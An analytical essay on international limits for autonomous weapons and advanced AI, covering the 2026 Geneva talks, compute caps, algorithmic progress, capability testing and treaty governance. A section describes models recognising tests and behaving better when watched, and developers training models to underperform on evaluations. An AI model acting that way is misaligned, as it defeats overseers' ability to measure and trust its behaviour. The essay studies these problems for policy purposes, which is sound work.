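Most of the substance was in a list of measures. Commanders were to restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could make by itself. They were also to make sure that someone could deactivate the system in time or that it could disable itself. An outsider could check an army's orders against at least some of these limits, which is much harder to do with a phrase like "human judgement".

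The general requirement survived, and delegates now called it "control and human judgement". Britain had supported this word order because people exercise judgement, whereas states put control measures in place. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week, records In den Bosch listing the requirement among the agreed elements, along with measures specifying how people exercise that control and judgement.

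The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter. This was one of the firmest limits, but it had been dropped from the draft by July 2026. The ICRC wanted to limit the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military target, but an army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and return it to civilian use by noon.

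On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The chair softened another provision because it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon. Under the new wording, states would instead ensure that its use and likely effects "can be understood".

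The third clause on unpredictability deals with systems that change during a mission. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a system's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning in real time. This requirement was kept as paragraph 36(d). The chair had replaced "substantially" in an intermediate draft with "material" because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, but "material" is not much more exact. Turkey stated for the record that the clause does not prevent a system from navigating or protecting itself within parameters that a person has authorised.

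Suppose an army sends out a drone to attack tanks in a set area for two hours. If the drone continues into a third hour or starts attacking trucks, it has changed a parameter. But if its recognition software adjusts itself in flight and starts classifying some tractors as tanks, the drone will attack those tractors even though its order to attack tanks hasn't changed. The December draft's mention of machine learning suggests that the drafters wanted to prevent this too, but the clause covers only changes to the mission, not changes to how the system recognises its targets.

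American policy addresses that problem more directly. Under the rules summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system whose operating state changes, for example through machine learning, must be tested and evaluated again. A drone cannot be retested in mid-flight, so the rule in effect discourages any learning that would affect targeting during a mission.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

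Supporters of a treaty agree with their opponents that the laws of war already apply, but argue that these general rules leave each army to decide how much unpredictability or delegation is acceptable. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. A binding text would set common limits before armies build their forces and tactics around these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, says reports of such systems being tested and used in battle are already increasing.

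A treaty could also add prohibitions to existing law. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using them would not pose a significant risk of breaking that law. A soldier who surrenders or is wounded becomes protected at once, and a machine may not detect the change. The ICRC also fears that police forces or armed groups would acquire such weapons. The September report has no ban of this kind, so making it binding would not address these concerns.

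Support for negotiations has grown. In September 2025, 39 parties to the convention joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention.

The United States opposes a ban partly because it expects automation to save lives. Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes a 2018 American paper arguing that automated targeting could let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". A tired or frightened soldier makes mistakes that a well-tested system might avoid, and a ban on autonomy would prevent that improvement. The United States already has its own requirements for testing and human judgement, though Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*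 (2026) emphasises that US policy does not prohibit these weapons. The United States favours voluntary norms, which governments can revise as they learn more, without ratifying an amendment.

Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that there are no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. Like Mahan at The Hague in 1899, Russia does not want to prohibit a weapon before anyone has shown what harm it does.

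The American argument about accuracy is strong against a complete ban, but the group's text does not propose one. A weapon that reliably strikes the right targets and stays within known limits would pass the test on effects. The argument works better against the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which would apply no matter how accurate the weapon became. Russia's position is weaker because Russia accepts a duty of control but lets each government define what that duty requires.

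Treaty supporters have not worked out how to verify compliance. The December draft relies on national reviews and a voluntary exchange of practices. A rival could rarely tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target, and a design test would be no easier to check. Common rules could still guide armies that want to obey the law, and would give courts and critics a standard to apply when mission logs become available. The rules would offer little protection against a government willing to lie about its software.

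### The Seventh Review Conference

The September report recommended that the parties endorse its elements at their review conference in November and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing. It complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the outcome fell well below its expectations.

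A cross-regional group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the group proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028.

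The conference opened on 16 November and ended on 21 November, a day late. By its midpoint, the count of supporters had risen again, to 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Because the conference decided by consensus, that majority could not overcome opposition from the United States and Russia.

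The parties instead gave the group a mandate to work out an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the group will recommend one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, takes a view closer to the ICRC's.

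Postponing the decision on whether the text will be legally binding has kept the main military powers in the talks, but the question still affects the drafting. The paragraph on manufacture was dropped partly because "shall" sounded like treaty language. Turkey accepted "must" in the September report only on the understanding that it reflected obligations each state already had. Supporters of a treaty therefore risk giving up strong provisions to win consensus and still getting a non-binding text.

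In 2028 any one of the 128 parties will again be able to block a protocol. States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

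## Numerical limits in proposed AI agreements

The Geneva description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. People drafting limits on advanced AI would like a similar test, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training. Most of them therefore base their limits on training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers perform while adjusting a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour.

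The number of operations in a training run can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations per second at the usual precision, so sixteen of them at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

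Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which is why proposed agreements count it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals and found that most use a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. A large training run also needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders may notice it before the model is finished. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers it defensible to verify compute in the near term, but calls compute a "feasible warning indicator, not capability itself".

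### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They believe that AI much smarter than people would probably escape human control and could kill everyone. Their treaty would stop anyone from building such AI until it could be done safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the treaty.

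The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so the draft's working rules are numerical limits.

| Quantity | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | 10²⁴ | Larger runs are banned |
| Operations in further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10²³ | Larger runs are banned |
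| Operations in a training run | 10²² | Larger runs need approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100s or the equivalent | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a cluster above the limit. The chip limit also supports the ban on large runs, because sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft counts operations both as performed and as converted to a standard precision, and uses the higher figure, so that developers can't lower the count by using less precise arithmetic.

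The paper says its numbers "should still be treated only as guesses". It would ban training above a cap set slightly below the 3×10²⁴ operations used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, at least a hundred times the proposed cap. Existing models above the cap could stay in use, because copies of many are already public.

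Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent and argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Nobody disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but the American and Soviet governments argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it. Declared training runs should cause fewer such disputes, because inspectors can count operations far more exactly than seismologists could estimate yields. The greater uncertainty is what a given number of operations can produce.

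### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold with milder consequences. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may still build and sell the model, and can try to show that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can do this without new legislation, much as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its schedules without amending its articles.

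A guessed threshold works better as a presumption than as a ban. If the European threshold is too low, a developer does unnecessary safety work, whereas if the MIRI threshold is too low, the world goes without a harmless and perhaps useful model. MIRI accepts that risk because it reasons that setting the threshold too high could be fatal.

Scholefield and colleagues found that thresholds in other treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. The yield limits that officials reportedly wanted in 1974 ranged from 75 to 600 kilotons, a factor of eight. The AI thresholds vary more partly because some trigger oversight and others trigger a ban, but mainly because nobody has established how much compute makes a model dangerous.

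### What a fixed cap permits after two years

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need less compute each year to produce a model of given ability. If the amount falls by a factor *g* every year, a fixed cap *F* will permit, after *t* years, what this much compute would have produced at the start:

F × gᵗ

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives a best guess of 10 for *g*, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If *g* stayed at 10, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would after two years permit a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations when the treaty was signed. The equivalent would be 4×10²⁴ operations if *g* stayed at 2, and 2.5×10²⁷ if it stayed at 50.

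The lower threshold erodes just as fast. After two years at the central rate, a run of 10²² operations would produce a model that had previously taken 10²⁴. A developer could then use sixteen unmonitored chips for a week or two and lawfully train, without telling anyone, a model as capable as one at the ban's original limit.

Other estimates give very different results. The last column of the table shows how long a safety margin would last if the cap were one-hundredth of the level at which danger begins.

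| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Starting-year equivalent of a 10²⁴ run after two years | Years until a hundredfold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 2.6×10²⁴ | 9.8 |
| Scher and colleagues, in the draft | 3× | 9×10²⁴ | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 3.6×10²⁵ | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10²⁶ | 2.0 |
| Scher, one month after the draft | 20× | 4×10²⁶ | 1.5 |

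Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, derived their figure by placing models on a single capability scale, *C*, and relating it to training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The formula has the same form as the one relating an explosion's magnitude to its yield, except that *b* changes over time. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, while *k* averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the researchers could estimate *k* from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the separate estimates give yearly factors of about 4, 5 and 20.

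About a month after the draft, in December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025) revised the draft's assumption, using the least compute that had reached each of several scores on a benchmark index. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 or about 60 per year, depending on how the results were averaged. Scher settled on an expected factor of 20, with a range from 2 to 200, and conceded that the earlier figure of 3 had left out improvements made after the main phase of training. Critics replied that the method was unreliable, since some capability levels gave a factor of 2 and one gave about 30,000, and that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks. They were right that the estimate was imprecise, but one of them still forecast that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold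 in a year.

A compute cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, but it might also slow that improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from using more compute, because a few inventions save more compute in larger runs. In its experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the modern transformer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3×10¹⁶. Developers held below a cap could not get the larger savings. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found that the compute needed falls by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay fixed.

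This is the best reason to think that a cap could last, but the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the proposed limit. Gundlach's figure also excludes gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. For instance, developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. An early distilled model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, so developers working under the cap would have many larger models to distil from.

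### Computation after training

A training cap does not count the computation used to run a finished model. The draft's definition of training covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so it excludes this computation. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better with more time. Daley points out that running a model for longer can add new capabilities without a new training run. A model may therefore become more dangerous after its developer has complied with every limit on how it was made.

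Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark result has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If that continued for two years, the same result would cost between a twenty-fifth and a hundredth as much. Some of the saving comes from competition and better hardware, which a ban on algorithm research would not affect.

The separate cap of 10²³ covers further training of older models. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, the adaptation of a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. One per cent of 10²⁵ is 10²³, so the cap would allow most fine-tuning of models trained with up to 10²⁵ and would mainly stop heavier retraining.

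Drafters could also try to limit the computation used to run models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) suggests that if dangerous results require enough computation, only large clusters could produce them, and the treaty would already monitor those. But the paper also notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The computation used to run a model would also be harder to count than the computation used to train it, which a developer can report once, because it depends on what every user does with the model.

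### Limits on measured capability

A limit on what a model can do would cover improvement from every source, including better algorithms and running the model for longer. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit if abilities could be predicted before training. Inspectors could test the model at intervals during training, and the draft lets them request partly trained copies and order a pause. However, they would still detect an ability only after the model had acquired it.

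This matters more for AI than it did for nuclear tests. The 1974 understanding could excuse a slight, unintended breach because the explosion had destroyed the device. But a model that turns out to be too capable still exists, and Barnett calls verifiably deleting all its copies an unsolved problem.

The test result will also contain errors. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, at the 95 per cent level. Using 400 similar questions would halve that margin. Poor instructions or too little time would make every score too low, and adding questions would not correct this.

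Even an accurate score may not show how dangerous a model is. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about viruses is much easier than helping a novice make one. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would take far longer than a set of questions and would need a safe substitute for the weapon.

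A treaty might instead set its limit on a general scale like the one Ho and colleagues built from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimate each model's capability, *C*, and each benchmark's difficulty, *D*, from the relation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. An error of that size would be enough to put one company's model above the limit and a near-equal rival's below it.

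The parties would also have to agree on which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it twice the weight. Some companies' models are better at programming than their overall scores suggest, and others are better with images, so each government would have a reason to favour tests that made its own companies' models look less capable. The scale is also unreliable for detecting faster AI progress. In simulations where progress did not accelerate, the researchers' detection method reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. Epoch AI, which publishes an index based on this work, changed its statistical method in November 2026 to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. The change makes the errors easier to state, but the parties would still have to decide which abilities the treaty should limit.

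### When a model recognises a test

Models can often tell that someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), working with the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest one from each major American company scored higher than its predecessors.

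A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous mentions of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. Suppose that a model behaves dangerously in 5 per cent of real cases, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of dangerous behaviour would be 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the real rate. With 10,000 tests, the inspectors would report a precise but wrong range of about 0.36 to 0.64 per cent.

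This is a systematic error, like the seismic bias that made Soviet nuclear tests look too large, so running more tests does not reduce it. Testers have to estimate its size from evidence that the error doesn't affect, as seismologists did with waves that bypassed the hot rock under Nevada.

Calibration in this sense would mean checking the tests against a case whose answer the testers already know, and researchers can build such a case. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that leaves a known marker in its output when it treats a prompt as a test, so researchers can check whether their methods detect recognition that the model never mentions. This is somewhat like using an explosion of known yield to calibrate measurements at a single site, because a method that succeeds on a purpose-built model may fail on an ordinary one. Inspectors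 could also compare test results with records of ordinary use, but an unreleased model has none. They could instead weaken the signals inside a model that correspond to recognising a test and then repeat the test, but this requires access to the model's internals, which a company or a government may refuse to give.

Unlike seismic bias, bias in AI test results can run in either direction. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also hide an ability or cheat to get a higher score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments that strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested, and the effect on behaviour varied in size and direction between models. A single correction, like the 0.35 magnitude units for Kazakhstan, would therefore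 make some results less accurate.

The rock under Kazakhstan also stayed the same from one test to the next, so a few known yields could be used to calibrate estimates for years. Each new AI model, however, needs its own calibration. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to reveal whether one model recognized an evaluation could do little better than chance with another. They also wrote that "evaluation awareness has no well-defined ground truth", whereas an explosion has a definite yield even if it is poorly measured.

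A government could also exploit the error. A developer can train a model to do badly on tests and check privately that it does. This is closer to hiding an explosion in a cavity, though without the digging, than to the natural bias from Soviet geology, which the Soviet Union could not alter.

Misleading test scores may not require intent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on documents describing how evaluations work made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned being tested. If a treaty's test methods became public, they could enter the training data of every later model. The same paper gives one reason to prefer limits on ability over limits on behaviour, citing evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

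### Conservative caps and scheduled revision

Supporters of compute limits concede most of these weaknesses. Barnett argues that governments should act early and set conservative limits because nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. A low cap would rule out some useful models, though the draft would reduce this loss by allowing exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. How long the extra margin lasts depends on which estimate of progress is right.

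Regular revision could restore the margin as it erodes, and the draft lets a technical body change the caps. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for annual reviews and another for reviews every couple of months. At Epoch AI's central rate, the cap would be too high by a factor of ten after a year, but only by a factor of about 1.5 after two months.

The parties could also agree in advance that the cap will fall by a set factor each year, so that lowering it would not require a vote. They would have to guess the factor. If they chose 3 and the right factor was 10, the cap would be about eleven times too high after two years (100/9). Monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would help them correct the guess, because inspectors would know how much compute each run used and could test the resulting model. Scher and colleagues include this band partly for that purpose. This monitoring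 is the draft's closest equivalent to the exchange of known yields in 1974, but unlike that exchange, it would continue for as long as the treaty did.

Limits become harder to enforce as they are lowered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight proposed agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as the threshold falls. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft's cluster limit is already about 600 times smaller, so inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and whistleblowers to find most violations.

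The nuclear test threshold proposed in 1988 would have fallen as seismic monitoring improved. An AI cap would have to fall whether or not monitoring improved, because dangerous models would take less and less compute to train. If algorithms kept improving at Epoch AI's central estimate, the sixteen-chip limit would have to be cut a hundredfold within two years, to less than a fifth of one H100, to keep restricting the same models. Long before that, governments would be trying to monitor ordinary computers. A numerical cap can therefore last more than a few years only if progress in algorithms turns out to be slow, or if the parties can slow it.

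## Purpose clauses, expert bodies and expiry rules in proposed AI agreements

A compute cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so people drafting AI agreements also propose rules that don't depend on a number. These would ban some research because of what it could lead to, let experts change the limits, and set in advance when the limits end.

### Research that "would materially advance" superintelligence

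The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits research as well as training. Article VIII restricts work that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a single invention can make a cap ineffective with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress at once.

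The article lists four kinds of restricted research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods of training across scattered sites that would escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities.

This resembles the ban by purpose in the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty depends on what a government wants a culture for, while Article VIII depends on what a discovery would make possible, whatever the researcher intended. A test of intention would miss most of the relevant work, since someone who makes training cheaper need not be trying to build a superintelligence. But a test of effect is harder to apply before an experiment starts, because the effect may be unknown until the experiment ends, whereas the researcher's intention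 already exists.

Suppose a hospital team building a model to read scans finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual data. The article permits and even encourages medical applications, but the method belongs to the first restricted category if it also works on language models. The team can't be sure whether it does without trying it on one, and that experiment could itself be restricted research. The article restricts methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, but gives no figure for either word.

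The team would probably take its question to a national agency, which the draft requires every party to have. The agency explains the categories to researchers working near the boundary and receives confidential reports of accidental discoveries. The agency would rely on rulings from the Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body, to which each party sends a representative. The division sorts restricted work into prohibited research and "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and it can move the boundary between them.

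The draft gives this division no voting rule and leaves a gap in its powers. Article VIII lets the technical body modify the research categories through the process in Article III. But Article III lists the articles whose technical details the body may propose to change, and that list omits Article VIII, which appears only in a separate paragraph on urgent changes. A government that disliked a ruling could therefore argue that the division had no power to make it. The intended meaning is fairly clear, but the meaning of "currently consisting of" in the ABM Treaty was also fairly clear, and that did not prevent a dispute over it.

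Two other provisions reduce the need for judgement. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list. A new technique is therefore forbidden until the technical body adds it to the list, unlike a new chemical, which stays off the chemical schedules until the parties add it. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove a motive.

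Neither provision covers small experiments, which are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them, track their job changes and place auditors in risky organisations. They admit that a project taking a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

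They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it. Courts have not settled whether the US Constitution allows this, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. A ban on publishing or teaching certain AI methods would probably face the same constitutional challenge, and would affect far more people.

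### Prohibition until someone judges it safe

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Scher and colleagues, who quote the statement, suggest more detailed conditions for lifting the limits they propose. These include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a single AI project under international monitoring.

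A petition can leave open who would certify a consensus, but in a treaty this would probably become the most disputed term, because a finding of safety would lift the limits on an enormously valuable technology. In a July 2026 study of how an agreement to limit AI should end, Finke expects companies to work to satisfy any condition regardless of its intent. Others might try to keep the limits in place after the danger had passed.

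One option is for the parties to ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, and to end the agreement if it no longer lowers the risk much. But a government might accept more risk than the council would, or worry more about mass unemployment than about extinction. Finke thinks governments would see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join the agreement.

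The parties could instead require a specific technical result. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If a treaty had made the first test its condition, the parties would have declared the system safe too early.

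### Who may change the limits

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto a decision of the technical body. The council appoints the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the limit on unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

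The council can also amend the treaty's articles by consensus, so either of its two governments can stop any change. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, one government can only delay a change to the schedules. The other parties to the draft treaty may recommend amendments but have no vote on changes, and they are invited to a review conference every three years.

The drafters see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits. That reasoning works for a limit that stays equally strict over time, but a compute cap weakens unless Washington and Beijing agree to lower it. The thirty-day power does little to stop this gradual weakening. At Epoch AI's central estimate, the compute needed for a given model falls by about 17 per cent in thirty days. The power would be more useful after a sudden invention on the scale of the transformer, but either government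 could let the emergency rule lapse a month later.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, would give experts more authority. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the treaty's compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. A model above the threshold would face scrutiny, not a ban. The institutes would examine it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and its developer would have to convince them that it did not pose an unacceptable risk. If the institutes decided that it did, the states would have to make sure that development paused.

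| Decision | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the compute threshold | Technical body proposes; the United States or China can veto | Safety institutes decide; no voting rule |
| Urgent changes | Director-General alone, for 30 days | No special procedure |
| Stopping a training run | Automatic ban above the cap; inspectors can order a pause below it | Institutes judge the risk; states enforce a pause |
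| Amending the main text | Consensus of the Executive Council | Not specified |

The lack of a voting rule is a serious omission, because the proposal does not settle whose view would prevail if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about a threshold or a model. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. If so, each government would have to trust the other country's institute to judge that country's models.

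The institutes may also be unable to do everything the treaty requires of them. The British institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. The treaty's proponents would also let institutes demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk stays below a set figure. For new reactors, American nuclear regulators use a figure of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to the core. Engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there is no comparable record for an AI system escaping human control.

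### Five years, then conditions

Finke looked for precedents in START, the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention. Finke also examined the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None of them set criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had succeeded, so Finke proposes some.

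Finke assumes a compute cap agreed between China and the NATO countries, with a few weaker AI developers outside the agreement. The parties would relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps. The most important criterion for choosing a condition for raising the cap is accuracy, meaning that the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Below accuracy, Finke ranks, in order, how far the condition preserves each state's freedom to decide for itself, how easily everyone can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

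| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
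| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and some seem generous. The study grades an absence of incidents "high" for verifiability, yet notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused an incident. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also stage an incident.

The recommendation combines the second and last rows. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing its limits. These would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the ozone convention, which committed its parties mainly to research and left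 binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would reverse that order, imposing limits at once and setting the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

A short term might persuade hesitant governments to sign, as it persuaded the coffee exporters. But because an extension needs agreement, a government that wants the limits to end can refuse both the conditions and the extension. Companies that expect this can spend the last year preparing to expand, as Finke recognises. A fixed cap would also become less restrictive if research continued. At Epoch AI's central estimate, developers could after five years do within the cap what had originally taken 100,000 times as much compute, so the parties would be debating whether to relax a limit that no longer restricted much.

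A party could also leave early, citing extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the cap before that state catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was twelve months, but builders had completed one leading facility in about four, so Finke recommends four. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author examined. Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all if no outsider could realistically develop advanced AI.

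Scher and colleagues chose unlimited duration and twelve months' notice of withdrawal because they worry about what a departing state might do. During that year, the state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. If it later moves towards superintelligence, the other parties may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. A government could therefore leave the treaty but still not be free to pursue superintelligence, which would be its most likely reason for leaving.

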